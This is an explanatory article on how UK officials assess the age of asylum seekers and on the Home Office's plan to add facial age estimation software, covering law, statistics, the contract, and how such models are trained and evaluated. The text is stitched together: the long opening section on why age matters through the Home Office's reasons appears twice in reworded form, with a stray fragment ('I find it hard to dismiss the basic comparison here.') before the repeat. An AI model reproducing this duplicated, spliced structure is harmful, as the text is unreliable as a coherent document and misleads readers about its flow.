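# Age assessment by AI and the human review that catches its errors

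## Why a decision about age matters, and the plan to use software in it

Age assessment is how a public authority decides someone's age when no reliable document settles the question. In the United Kingdom, it comes up mostly in asylum cases, when a person arrives without papers, often by small boat across the Channel, and officials doubt their claim to be under 18. According to *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026), a statistical release from the Home Office, the UK's immigration and border ministry, 6,420 people had a first age assessment in the year to March 2026. Between 2010 and 2020, the yearly figure ranged from 300 to 1,200. Much of the rise follows the growth in small-boat arrivals, who are less likely to hold documents and made up 42% of asylum claimants in the latest year, compared with 5% six years earlier.

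Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. Websites already use it to decide what young people may see, and the Home Office is testing it as an aid to immigration officers. No officer uses it at the UK border yet, so humans made all the known wrong decisions about age there.

### What changes at 18

An unaccompanied child goes into the care of a local authority (a council), which must house and support them under the Children Act 1989, often with a foster family and a place at school. Adults get none of this, but those who would otherwise be destitute can apply to the Home Office for accommodation and a cash allowance. They can also attend a further education course if a college admits them, though they may have to pay.

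Children's asylum claims are also handled differently. The Home Office's *Assessing age* (2026), the guidance its caseworkers follow, requires a responsible adult at a child's main asylum interview and an interviewer trained to question children, and it notes that a lawyer is much more likely to attend. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds two safeguards from the UN refugee agency's guidelines: more benefit of the doubt when officials judge whether a child's account is credible, and attention to forms of persecution that only children face. A child wrongly treated as an adult misses all these safeguards. If the Home Office later accepts that the person was a child, it may not decide the claim on what they said while treated as an adult, and can use the earlier interview only to ask about notable discrepancies.

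McKeon reported for the Press Association, in *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers*, that being under 18 can also affect whether a claim succeeds in some cases. The immigration rules contain a separate permission to stay for unaccompanied children. The effect of age on the outcome is one reason adults sometimes claim to be younger than they are. The Home Office says some do so to prevent their removal from the country.

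Age also affects whether officials can detain someone. The law allows them to detain an unaccompanied child only in very exceptional circumstances, while an adult can be detained under the ordinary rules, though most people whom the Home Office assesses as adults are not detained. In *Ali* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that detaining a child outside those limits is unlawful even if officials reasonably believed the child was an adult, and the Home Office may have to pay damages. Police can also arrest someone on arrival on suspicion of piloting a small boat. According to the guidance, that person may be on remand in an adult prison very soon afterwards, with little chance to ask for a second look at their age.

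For those who stay out of detention, the danger comes mostly from their housing. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, has found children as young as 14 sharing rooms with unrelated adults without safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*.

The opposite mistake places an adult in a foster home or classroom, where other children are then at risk. The Home Office owes those children the same legal duty of protection. The guidance warns officers that giving the benefit of the doubt creates this risk, and tells them to share their doubts with the local authority so that it can take precautions. Ministers have stressed this side of the problem. Rainbow Radio's *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers from next year* (2026) reported that when the contract for the software became public,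 Alex Norris, the minister for border security and asylum, spoke of adult migrants making false claims. Some children also say they are adults, because a trafficker has told them to or because they want to stay with older friends or find paid work.

### From doubt to decision

Officers start with documents. They must ask everyone who claims to be a child for evidence of age. An original passport or national identity card that they can verify usually settles the question. A birth certificate normally needs to be supported by another official document with a photograph. A photocopy of a document, or a picture of one on a phone, carries much less weight. If there is no reliable evidence and officials doubt the claimed age, the claimant becomes an age-disputed person.

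Immigration officers then make the initial age decision, at or soon after arrival, based on appearance and demeanour. They may consider height, build, facial hair, skin, voice, posture, eye contact and how the person copes with being questioned. The guidance includes caveats for nearly all of these. Boys in some populations grow facial hair early, hard journeys make people look older, trauma changes behaviour, and someone else may have chosen the person's clothes. Officers can treat the person as an adult, accept that they are a child, or treat them as a child until someone has looked further into their age.

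Without documents, an earlier assessment or an admission, officers can treat someone as an adult only if there is little or no evidence for the claimed age and two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest someone "significantly over 18". One must be of at least chief immigration officer grade or equivalent. The second officer must see the person face to face, with at least as much information as the first, and either talk to them or watch them interact with others. The officer cannot rely on a photograph instead, because it is flat and static, and because lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old someone looks. This guidance is awkward for the Home Office's plan to give officers an age estimate computed from a photograph, although the estimate would supplement the meeting rather than replace it.

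No number defines "significantly over 18". The guidance calls the threshold deliberately high and says that in objectively borderline cases, for example between 16 and 20, a decision must not be based on appearance and demeanour alone. If a social worker is present and thinks the person is a child, it becomes "highly unlikely" that officers could confidently decide otherwise. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the policy in 2021 in *BF (Eritrea)*. Officers had treated the claimant as an adult, but fuller assessments found that he was under 18, according to the judgment published by the National Archives. In Jha's account, the court's view was that people should challenge individual errors, and that the risk of such errors did not make the whole policy unlawful.

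Where doubt remains, the third outcome applies. The Home Office records the claimed date of birth as disputed, without accepting it, and refers an unaccompanied person to a local authority. At the British border posts in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, officers refer the person to the local police instead. The local authority may accept the claimed age without a formal assessment, assess the person itself, or ask the National Age Assessment Board to do so. The board is a Home Office body made up mainly of social workers. It began work on 31 March 2023, going by the update history of UK Visas and Immigration's *Assessing age for asylum applicants* (2011).

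Both bodies must carry out a Merton-compliant assessment, named after a 2003 High Court case against the London Borough of Merton. Social workers ask the young person open questions about family, schooling and recent life, and allow for tiredness and trauma. Except in obvious cases, they cannot rely on appearance or demeanour alone. They must let the young person respond to the points against them before reaching a conclusion, and must give reasons for it. The young person does not have to prove anything. The assessors decide on the balance of probabilities, and if they still doubt whether someone is over 18, they should conclude that the person is a child.

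| Type of assessment | Who decides | Usual length | Number, July 2025 to March 2026 | Share found to be adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial age decision | Immigration officers | Made at pace, on or near arrival | 4,320 | 51% |
| Local authority assessment | Council social workers | Hours if abbreviated; up to 6 to 8 weeks on average if full | 3,102 | 28% |
| National Age Assessment Board assessment | Home Office social workers | Hours if abbreviated; about 4 weeks on average if full | 288 | 58% |

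The last column, from the same Home Office release, excludes cases that were pending, withdrawn or closed for administrative reasons, so the board's share is a percentage of only 91 results. People who are plainly adults tend to be assessed only at the border and never reach a social worker, so the gap between 51% and 28% does not measure how often officers are wrong. In 44% of initial age decisions, officers judged the person to be significantly over 18. In 6% the person admitted to being an adult, in 32% officers accepted that the person was a child, and in 18% the person was to be treated as a child for the time being.

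Whether an age assessment is binding depends on who carried it out and who requested it. An assessment by the National Age Assessment Board binds the Home Office, and also binds the council if the council requested it. If the Home Office requested it, the council may disagree, and one authority can then treat a young person as a child while the other treats them as an adult. A council's own assessment does not bind the Home Office, which must give it considerable weight and in most cases follows it. The Home Office's *The operation of the National Age Assessment Board* states that no assessment method, including a Merton-compliant assessment, can fix an exact age.

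This process routinely checks only one of its two kinds of error, which matters a great deal for how software might affect it. An adult who is given the benefit of the doubt and treated as a child is routinely referred to a local authority, where trained staff may notice the mistake. A child whom two officers have classed as an adult has no right of appeal, but receives a letter explaining that they can approach a council. A reassessment, meaning any later human assessment of a person whose age has already been decided, then depends on the young person, a lawyer, a charity or a housing provider taking the case to a council. Of the people whose first assessment in the second half of 2025 classed them as adults, 17% had been found to be children by the following April.

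### What the software is, and what it is not

The Home Office plans to use facial age estimation, which needs one photograph and no database, and cannot identify the person. Developers train it on faces of people whose ages are known, and its output is an age, a range, or a yes or no on whether the person is above a given age. Several newspapers and broadcasters described the plan as "AI facial recognition", a different technology that compares a face with one or more stored images to establish who someone is. Developers train facial recognition on pairs of photographs labelled by identity.

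Unlike an age estimate, which depends only on how a person looks, a genuine passport gives a date of birth taken from an earlier record. The officer checks that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. The date may still be false, because people in some countries can obtain papers improperly.

### How the plan came about

Before it turned to face software, the Home Office considered biological methods of assessing age. In December 2021 its chief scientific adviser asked an independent group, the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, for advice on them. The committee recommended X-rays of the wisdom teeth and of the hand and wrist, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the knee and the collarbone. It said these should supplement social workers' assessments and be used only to test whether a claimed age was possible. It advised against using them to estimate someone's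 age or to decide whether they were over 18, which is the kind of answer the face software gives. Regulations naming these methods came into force in January 2024, but the Home Office does not commission the methods and is no longer pursuing them.

In an immigration white paper of May 2025, the UK government promised to explore new technology. On 22 July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, said in a written statement that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option (UK Parliament, *Age assessment checks*, 2025). She expected it to be fully integrated into the system during 2026, subject to testing. That September the Home Office (2025) published a tender notice for a £1.3 million contract due to start in January 2026. It sought an algorithm with "multiple use cases", so the software may also be used beyond the border.

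The price and the date both changed. At the end of May 2026 the Home Office awarded the work to Akhter Computers, a British supplier, for £322,000, about a quarter of the estimate. The three-year contract starts on 1 June 2026, with the German face-recognition company Cognitec as subcontractor, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. The Home Office's public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), published on 29 May, states that the software is not in operational use, that tests run throughout 2026, and that the aim is to introduce it at the border in 2027. The Biometric Update article is therefore wrong to describe the award as a move into operational use. Rainbow Radio's report put the rollout in mid-2027.

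Jha gave the same timetable on 2 November 2026. By then, Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) had called for the government to scrap the plan. In October, the campaign group Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* accused the home secretary of refusing to publish the official assessments of the plan's impact.

### The Home Office's reasons

The department's case for the software starts with how hard the job is. Officers meet people straight off small boats, are under pressure to process many arrivals quickly, and have to judge age, which no method can determine exactly. Mistakes in either direction can harm children. A software estimate takes seconds, requires no personal history and is repeatable. It costs a fraction as much as X-rays or MRI and involves no medical procedure. The technology is improving and already familiar from online age checks,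 and the department told The Independent that early trials had shown "promising performance and accuracy" (*AI facial recognition to estimate age of asylum seekers posing as children*, 2026).

According to the guide, officers would not use the software if they were satisfied from the outset that someone was a child. In other cases, the software's estimate would be one piece of information, and an officer would always make the decision. Merton-compliant assessments would continue. The department says it could build in a margin of error, as shops do when they ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25.

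I find it hard to dismiss the basic comparison here.

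## Why a decision about age matters, and the plan to use software in it

In an age assessment, a public authority decides how old someone is when no reliable document settles the question. In the United Kingdom, this happens mostly in asylum cases. A person arrives without papers, often by small boat across the Channel, and claims to be under 18, but officials doubt it. According to *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026), a statistical release from the Home Office, the ministry that runs immigration and the border, 6,420 people had a first age assessment in the year to March 2026. Between 2010 and 2020, the yearly figure was between 300 and 1,200. Much of the rise is linked to small-boat arrivals, who are less likely to hold documents and made up 42% of asylum claimants in the latest year, up from 5% six years earlier.

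Facial age estimation is software that estimates a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. Websites already use it to decide what young people may see, and the Home Office is testing it as an aid to immigration officers. No officer uses it at the UK border yet, so humans made all the known wrong age decisions there.

### What changes at 18

An unaccompanied child goes into the care of a local council, which in England must house and support them under the Children Act 1989, for instance with a foster family. An adult gets none of this, but can apply to the Home Office for accommodation and a cash allowance if they would otherwise be destitute. Adults can also attend a further education course if a college admits them, though they may have to pay.

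A child's asylum claim is also handled differently from an adult's. The Home Office's *Assessing age* (2026), the guidance its caseworkers follow, requires a responsible adult at a child's main asylum interview and an interviewer trained to question children, and it notes that a lawyer is much more likely to attend. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds two safeguards from the UN refugee agency's guidelines: officials should give children more benefit of the doubt when judging whether their accounts are credible, and consider forms of persecution specific to children. A child wrongly treated as an adult misses these protections. If the Home Office later accepts that the person was a child, it cannot decide the claim on what they said in the adult interview, and can use that interview only to ask about notable discrepancies.

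The Press Association's McKeon reported in *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers* that being under 18 can in some cases affect whether an asylum claim succeeds. The immigration rules also contain a separate permission to stay for unaccompanied children. Some adults therefore have a reason to claim to be younger than they are, and the Home Office says some do so to avoid being removed from the country.

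The decision about age also affects whether officials can detain someone. The law allows them to detain an unaccompanied child only in very exceptional circumstances, while adults are subject to the ordinary detention rules (though the Home Office does not detain most of the people it assesses as adults). In *Ali* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that detaining a child outside those limits is unlawful even if officials reasonably believed the child was an adult, and the Home Office may have to pay damages. The consequences can be more serious when criminal charges are involved. Officers can arrest people on arrival if they suspect them of piloting a small boat. According to the guidance, those people may be on remand in an adult prison very soon afterwards, with little chance to ask for a second assessment of their age. Since June 2025 the Home Office has tried to arrange a short assessment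 by social workers first.

For those who stay out of detention, the danger comes mostly from housing. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, has found children as young as 14 sharing rooms with unrelated adults without safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*.

The opposite mistake puts an adult in a foster home or a classroom. This puts other children at risk, and the Home Office owes them the same legal duty of protection. The guidance warns officers that giving the benefit of the doubt creates this risk, and tells them to make their doubts clear to the local authority so that it can take precautions. Rainbow Radio's *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers from next year* (2026) reported that when the contract for the software became public, Alex Norris, the minister for border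 security and asylum, spoke of adult migrants making false claims. Some children also say they are adults, because a trafficker has told them to, or because they want to stay with older friends or find paid work.

### From doubt to decision

Officers start with documents and must ask everyone who claims to be a child for evidence of age. An original passport or national identity card that they can verify usually establishes age. A birth certificate normally needs to be supported by another official document with a photograph, and a photocopy or a picture on a phone carries considerably less weight. If there is no reliable evidence and officials doubt the claimed age, they treat the claimant as an age-disputed person.

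Immigration officers make the initial age decision at or soon after arrival, based on appearance and demeanour. Under the guidance, they may consider height, build, facial hair, skin, voice, posture, eye contact and how the person copes with the questions, but nearly every item comes with a caveat. Boys in some cultures grow facial hair early, hard journeys make people look older, trauma changes behaviour, and someone else may have chosen the person's clothes. The decision has three possible outcomes: treat the person as an adult, accept that they are a child, or treat them as a child until their age has been assessed further.

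Without documents, an earlier assessment or an admission, officers can treat a person as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest someone "significantly over 18", and there is little or no evidence for the claimed age. One of the officers must be at least a chief immigration officer or equivalent. The second officer must see the person face to face, with at least as much information as the first, and either talk to them or watch them interact with others. A photograph is not an acceptable substitute because it is flat and static, and lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old someone looks. These objections are awkward for the Home Office's plan to give officers an age estimate computed from a photograph, although officers would still have to see the person face to face.

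The guidance gives no number for "significantly over 18" but calls the threshold deliberately high. It says that appearance and demeanour must not be the sole basis for a decision in objectively borderline cases, for example between 16 and 20. If a social worker is present and thinks the person is a child, it is "highly unlikely" that officers could confidently decide otherwise. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the policy in 2021 in *BF (Eritrea)*. The judgment on the National Archives website records that fuller assessments found the claimant to be under 18. According to Jha, the court said that people should challenge individual errors, and that the risk of such errors did not make the whole policy unlawful.

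The third outcome applies where doubt remains. The Home Office records the claimed date of birth, marks it as disputed and refers an unaccompanied person to a local authority. At the British border posts in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, officers refer the person to the local police instead. The local authority may accept the claimed age without a formal assessment, assess the person itself, or ask the National Age Assessment Board to do so. The board is a Home Office body made up mainly of social workers. It began work on 31 March 2023, going by the update history of UK Visas and Immigration's *Assessing age for asylum applicants* (2011).

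Both bodies must carry out a Merton-compliant assessment, named after a 2003 High Court case against the London Borough of Merton. Social workers ask the young person open questions about family, schooling and recent life, and allow for tiredness and trauma. Except in obvious cases, they cannot rely on appearance or demeanour alone. Before reaching a conclusion, they must give the young person a chance to respond to the points against them, and they must give reasons for the conclusion. The young person does not have to prove their age. Assessors decide on the balance of probabilities, and if they still doubt whether someone is over 18, they should conclude that the person is a child.

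| Type of assessment | Who decides | Usual length | Number, July 2025 to March 2026 | Share found to be adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial age decision | Immigration officers | Made at pace, usually on arrival | 4,320 | 51% |
| Local authority assessment | Council social workers | Hours if abbreviated; up to 6 to 8 weeks on average if full | 3,102 | 28% |
| National Age Assessment Board assessment | Home Office social workers | Hours if abbreviated; about 4 weeks on average if full | 288 | 58% |

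The last column, from the same Home Office release, leaves out pending and withdrawn cases and administrative closures, so the board's share is a percentage of only 91 results. The gap between 51% and 28% does not measure how often officers are wrong, because people who are plainly adults tend to be assessed once, at the border, and never reach a social worker. Of the initial age decisions, 44% found the person to be significantly over 18, 6% recorded that the person admitted being an adult, 32% accepted the person as a child, and 18% instructed that the person be treated as a child for the time being.

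A board assessment binds the Home Office, and it also binds the council if the council asked for it. If the Home Office asked for it, the council may disagree, and one authority can then treat the young person as a child while the other treats them as an adult. A council's own assessment does not bind the Home Office, but the Home Office must give it considerable weight and usually follows it. None of these methods fixes an exact age. The Home Office's *The operation of the National Age Assessment Board* states this limit expressly for Merton-compliant assessments.

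Whether an age decision is automatically checked depends on its outcome, which matters a great deal for how software might affect the process. An unaccompanied adult who gets the benefit of the doubt automatically goes on to a local authority, where somebody trained has a chance to notice. A child whom two officers have classed as an adult receives a letter explaining that they can approach a council, but has no right of appeal. A reassessment, meaning any later human assessment of a person whose age officials have already decided, then depends on the young person, a lawyer, a charity or a housing provider taking the case to a council. Of the people whose first assessment in the second half of 2025 classed them as adults, 17% had been found to be children by the following April.

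### What the software is, and what it is not

The Home Office plans to use facial age estimation, which several news outlets wrongly described as "AI facial recognition". Facial age estimation needs one photograph and no database, and it cannot identify the person. Its developers train it on faces of people whose true ages they know, and it gives an age, a range, or a yes or no on whether the person is above some threshold. Facial recognition establishes who someone is by comparing their face with a stored image or a database of images, and its developers train it on pairs of photographs labelled by identity.

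An age estimate depends entirely on how a person looks, whereas the date of birth in a genuine passport comes from an earlier record. An officer who examines a passport checks whether it is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. Even if it passes both checks, the date may be false, since people in some countries can obtain papers improperly.

### How the plan came about

The Home Office first considered using teeth and bones to assess age. In December 2021 its chief scientific adviser asked an independent group, the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, for advice on biological methods. The committee recommended four: X-rays of the wisdom teeth and of the hand and wrist, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the knee and the collarbone. It said these should supplement social workers' assessments and be used only to test whether a claimed age was possible. It advised against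 using them to estimate someone's age or to decide whether they were over 18. Regulations naming these methods came into force in January 2024, but the Home Office does not commission them and is no longer pursuing them. The face software estimates a person's age, which the committee had advised against doing with the biological methods.

In an immigration white paper of May 2025, the government promised to explore new technology. On 22 July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told the UK Parliament in a written statement, *Age assessment checks* (2025), that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option. She expected to integrate it fully into the system during 2026, subject to testing. That September a tender notice from the Home Office (2025) valued the contract at £1.3 million, with a start in January 2026. The Home Office sought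 an algorithm with "multiple use cases", so it may also be used beyond the border.

Both the price and the date changed. At the end of May 2026 the Home Office awarded the work to Akhter Computers, a British supplier, for £322,000, about a quarter of the estimate. The contract runs for three years from 1 June 2026, and the German face-recognition company Cognitec is the subcontractor, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. The Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), published on 29 May, states that the software is not in operational use, that tests run throughout 2026, and that the aim is to introduce it at the border in 2027. Rainbow Radio's report put the rollout in the middle of that year. The Biometric Update article was therefore premature in describing the award as a move into operational use.

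Jha gave the same timetable on 2 November 2026. By then, Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) had called for the government to scrap the plan. In October, *Email Shabana Mahmood*, by the campaign group Foxglove, accused the home secretary of refusing to publish the official assessments of the plan's impact.

### The Home Office's reasons

The department argues that age is hard for officers to judge because they meet people straight off small boats, are under pressure to process many arrivals quickly, and have no method that can determine age exactly. Mistakes in either direction can harm children. In the department's view, a software estimate takes seconds, requires no personal history, is repeatable, and costs a fraction as much as an X-ray or MRI, with no medical procedure. The department said in The Independent's *AI facial recognition to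 estimate age of asylum seekers posing as children* (2026) that the technology is improving, is already familiar from online age checks, and showed "promising performance and accuracy" in early trials.

Under the guide, officers who are satisfied from the outset that someone is a child would not use the software. In other cases it would add one piece of information, but an officer would always decide. Merton-compliant assessments would continue. The department says it could build in a margin of error, much as online checks for over-18s commonly require further proof from anyone whose estimated age is under 25.

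Much of this is reasonable, since the software would supplement two people's hurried impression of a stranger, and a second source with known limits could in principle improve on it. The difficulty is when the estimate would be made. Eagle's statement described officials who are unsure whether someone is over or under 18, but under the existing rules an unsure officer must already treat the person as a child and call in a local authority. An estimate can change the result for such a person only by making the officer sure. If the officer becomes sure that the person is an adult, the person loses the benefit of the doubt and the automatic referral. A low estimate could also lead an officer to reconsider when about to class a child as an adult. The Home Office promises "greater confidence" for frontline staff without saying which of these effects it expects to be common. Jha objects that the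 estimate would come before a social worker is involved and usually before a lawyer is, and could turn a deliberately cautious decision into one that shuts people out before anyone has heard their claim.

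## How software estimates age from a photograph

A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes three steps in estimating age from a photograph. Someone captures an image of the face, software converts the image into numbers, and a trained model turns those numbers into an age or an age range. Official testers do not ask how commercial products work internally, so published research systems are the best guide to the details. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) gives a full description of one such system, SwinAge, which flags doubtful birth dates in Aadhaar, India's national identity register.

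### From photograph to numbers

A poor photograph limits the accuracy of any age estimate made from it. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six commercial algorithms for NIST, the US standards agency. Some of the photographs came from US border crossings, where officers working under time pressure photograph travellers with a webcam. Heads are often turned, and a bright background can leave the face too dark. The algorithms did worse on these photographs than on ones of the same people taken in immigration offices. Photographs of people who have just left a small boat may well have similar faults.

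A detector then finds the face and marks the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. SwinAge rotates, shifts and scales the picture until these five points fit a standard template of 112 by 112 pixels. When the researchers left this step out, the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age) rose from 2.94 to 3.77 years. The step assumes that the person is roughly facing the camera, and it distorts faces turned to the side. A neural network processes any grid of pixels, so it gives an age even for a poor picture unless the developer has added a quality check. One celebrity photograph labelled as a 60-year-old got an estimate of about five months, which Athar and colleagues attributed to a wrong label or a faulty detection.

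Next, a neural network reduces the aligned picture to a list of numbers. The system in *Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation* (Paplhám, Franc and Moroz, 2026) uses a list of 512. Early programs measured facial proportions and wrinkles explicitly, but in current systems training determines what the numbers capture. Developers often start from a network already trained for another purpose. SwinAge, for example, starts from a face recognition network. Its developers left that network's 29 million parameters unchanged and trained only another 7 million on ages. Retraining the whole network reduced the error by just 0.03 years. The Home Office guide says that developers train age estimation and facial recognition in completely different ways. That overstates the difference for a system like SwinAge, although SwinAge outputs only an age.

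### What training rewards

During training, the model estimates the age of the person in a photograph, a formula called a loss function measures the error, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. SwinAge's training repeated this for 80,000 rounds, with 512 photographs in each. *MobileAgeNet* (2026) groups the main approaches by what the model predicts: a single number, a distribution over neighbouring ages, or the order of ages.

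For a single number, the simplest loss is the square of the error. A four-year miss costs sixteen times as much as a one-year miss, so training concentrates on avoiding large misses. One badly mislabelled photograph can therefore have a lot of influence. SwinAge starts with squared error and gradually moves to a loss that levels off:

loss = 1 − exp(−error² / 18)

With this formula, the penalty is about 0.05 for a one-year error and 0.39 for a three-year error, but almost exactly 1 for errors of both ten and twenty years. This protects the model from clerical errors. However, it also means that training does little to correct a large error on a real 15-year-old who looks 25, because the formula treats that error the same way as one caused by a typing mistake.

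Predicting a distribution makes use of the fact that people of 16, 17 and 18 look alike. In label distribution learning, which *From Age Estimation to Age-Invariant Face Recognition* (2025) describes, developers replace the label "17" with a spread of probabilities around 17, and the model scores well if its own spread matches. Paplhám and colleagues have their model output a best estimate and a standard deviation, σ, which expresses how unsure the estimate is:

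loss = error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A four-year error carries a penalty of 8 when σ is one year and about 1.9 when σ is four years, but the larger σ also raises the penalty for a perfect estimate from 0 to 1.4. The total penalty is therefore lowest when σ is large only for the faces the model tends to get wrong. An officer could do more with "19, give or take four years" than with "19", provided the stated uncertainty is right for people like the one being assessed.

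The ordering approach breaks age into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is over 15, over 16 or over 17. For a 17-year-old, an estimate of 25 means eight wrong answers, and an estimate of 18 means one. A model that treats every age as an unrelated category would count both estimates as equally bad.

*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one output for age and separate yes-or-no outputs for 12, 15, 18 and 21, the ages that matter most in law. It detected under-18s better than a model with the age output alone, but the researchers had also rebalanced the training photographs and left borderline ages out of the loss, so the extra outputs may not account for all of the improvement. Hanaoka and colleagues found that dedicated yes-or-no functions did no better than comparing an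 ordinary age estimate with the threshold. In an earlier benchmark that Gaul and colleagues cite, starting from a large, already trained network mattered more for accuracy than the details of the loss.

### Biological age and date of birth

All these methods estimate age from visible signs of ageing, but legal age is the time since birth. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age of unaccompanied asylum-seeking children* (2023), which recommended X-rays and scans to the Home Office, calls the first biological age and the second chronological age. Health, genes, nutrition and life experience affect how closely the two match. Smoking and heavy drinking make a face look older, according to studies cited in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026).

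The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000. Hanaoka and colleagues ran their six algorithms on 1,991 of the pictures. All six overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every picture, often by around five years, and the researchers could not explain why. The estimates also differed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm, although only things like hair, clothing and lighting had changed. The Home Office calls the technique repeatable, which may be true when the same photograph is run twice but is much less true across different photographs of the same person.

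Photographs of the same person at known ages help the software allow for how that person ages. In tests by Paplhám and colleagues on film and television stills, adding up to ten such photographs cut the average error from 3.81 to 2.27 years. Photographs of other people at the same ages cut it to 2.75 years, so about half a year of the improvement came from information about the individual. This cannot help someone whose age is disputed, because the photographs are useful only if the date of birth is known.

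The software also partly reproduces human impressions. One public photo collection includes both people's true ages and the ages strangers guessed from the pictures. SwinAge's estimates for these photos differed from the true ages by an average of 4.75 years and from the guesses by 4.22. A software estimate is therefore less independent of an officer's own impression than a document or a social worker's interview would be.

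### What the training photographs leave out

A model can only apply patterns it learned from its training photographs. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) notes that signs of ageing vary with ethnicity, sex and lifestyle. If few of the training faces resembled the person being assessed, the model bases its estimate on how other kinds of people age. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) traces errors that affect particular groups to faults in the training data or in how developers collected it. The network behind SwinAge had an average error of 6.99 years on Indian enrolment photographs before retraining and 2.94 years after training on 1.45 million of them, although the retraining also adapted it to the cameras.

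Training photographs often underrepresent children. Gaul and colleagues combined six public collections into about 303,000 training photographs and found few people under 15. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) states that models trained mostly on adults estimate children's ages poorly. Developers can address this by showing the model each age band equally often during training or by weighting errors on rarer groups more heavily.

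Neither remedy supplies photographs that nobody has collected. A 2026 government study quoted by POST named the shortage of good, representative data as the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness. The shortage is hard to fix for asylum seekers because developers need photographs with reliable birth dates, and many of them come from places with poor records. Even SwinAge's labels are birth dates that people declared, so its reported accuracy measures how closely its estimates match the ages in the register, including any that are wrong.

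Uneven training data also pulls estimates towards the ages that are common in it. Suppose 400 training photographs closely resemble a given photograph, and 100 of them show people aged 17 while 300 show people aged 23. The estimate that minimises squared error is their average age, 21.5. If the two ages were equally represented, it would be 20, which is still three years too high for a 17-year-old. Balancing the ages therefore reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

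Athar and colleagues found that, on average, the model overestimated the ages of people under 20 and underestimated those of people 60 and over in all seven collections they examined. The average overestimate for the younger group ranged from 0.3 years on the Indian photographs to 5.8 years on a celebrity collection with unreliable age labels. Human judges also tend to overestimate young people's ages, according to *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*. An officer and the software may therefore make the same mistake about a child close to 18, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the estimate.

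### Measuring the error

Five invented people show how the usual measures work. Here the software classes anyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult.

| Person | True age | Estimated age | Error | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 16 | +1 | Child |
| B | 16 | 19 | +3 | Adult |
| C | 17 | 16 | −1 | Child |
| D | 19 | 21 | +2 | Adult |
| E | 24 | 21 | −3 | Adult |

- **Mean absolute error** ignores the signs: (1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 2 years.
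- **Average bias** keeps them: (1 + 3 − 1 + 2 − 3) / 5 = +0.4 years, a slight tendency to overestimate.
- **Standard deviation** measures how widely the errors spread around their average. For the signed errors it is about 2.4 years. Hanaoka and colleagues calculate it from the absolute errors instead, which gives 1 year here, so figures from different sources may not be comparable.
- **Child-as-adult rate** is the share of people under 18 whom the method classes as 18 or over. B is the only one of the three children in that position, so the rate is 33%.

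If C's estimate had been 18 instead of 16, the mean absolute error would still be 2 years, but the child-as-adult rate would double to 67%. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe for children close to 18.

Reports use different names for the mistake of classing a child as an adult, so a reader comparing error rates has to check which group each rate covers. The Home Office, NIST and the Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee all call it a "false positive". Athar and colleagues call an error a "false rejection" if it wrongly denies someone a privilege and a "false acceptance" if it wrongly grants one. In India, under-fives enrol without fingerprints, so wrongly placing a four-year-old above the line at 5 is a false rejection. Wrongly placing a 17-year-old above the line at 18 is a false acceptance, because adults can vote and drive. By the same logic,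 classing a child as an adult in an asylum case would be a false rejection, because the protections belong to children.

### Bones and teeth

Teeth and bones pass through visible stages as they mature. An expert compares a scan with reference images from people of known age and reports the range of ages at which that stage occurs. The committee gave these figures for the four body parts it recommended:

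| Body part and scan | Ages at which it helps | Standard deviation | Males already mature at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth, X-ray | Up to about 18 | 1.5 to 2 years | About 3% to 30%, depending on the population |
| Hand and wrist, X-ray | Up to about 16 (females) or 18 (males) | 0.3 to 1.4 years (females), 0.2 to 2 (males) | 28% |
| Knee, MRI | Similar to hand and wrist | 0.6 to 2.5 years (females), 1.5 to 3 (males) | 25% |
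| Collarbone, MRI | 15 to 25 (females), 17 to 25 (males) | 1.3 to 3 years (females), 2 to 3 (males) | None; earliest seen at 21 |

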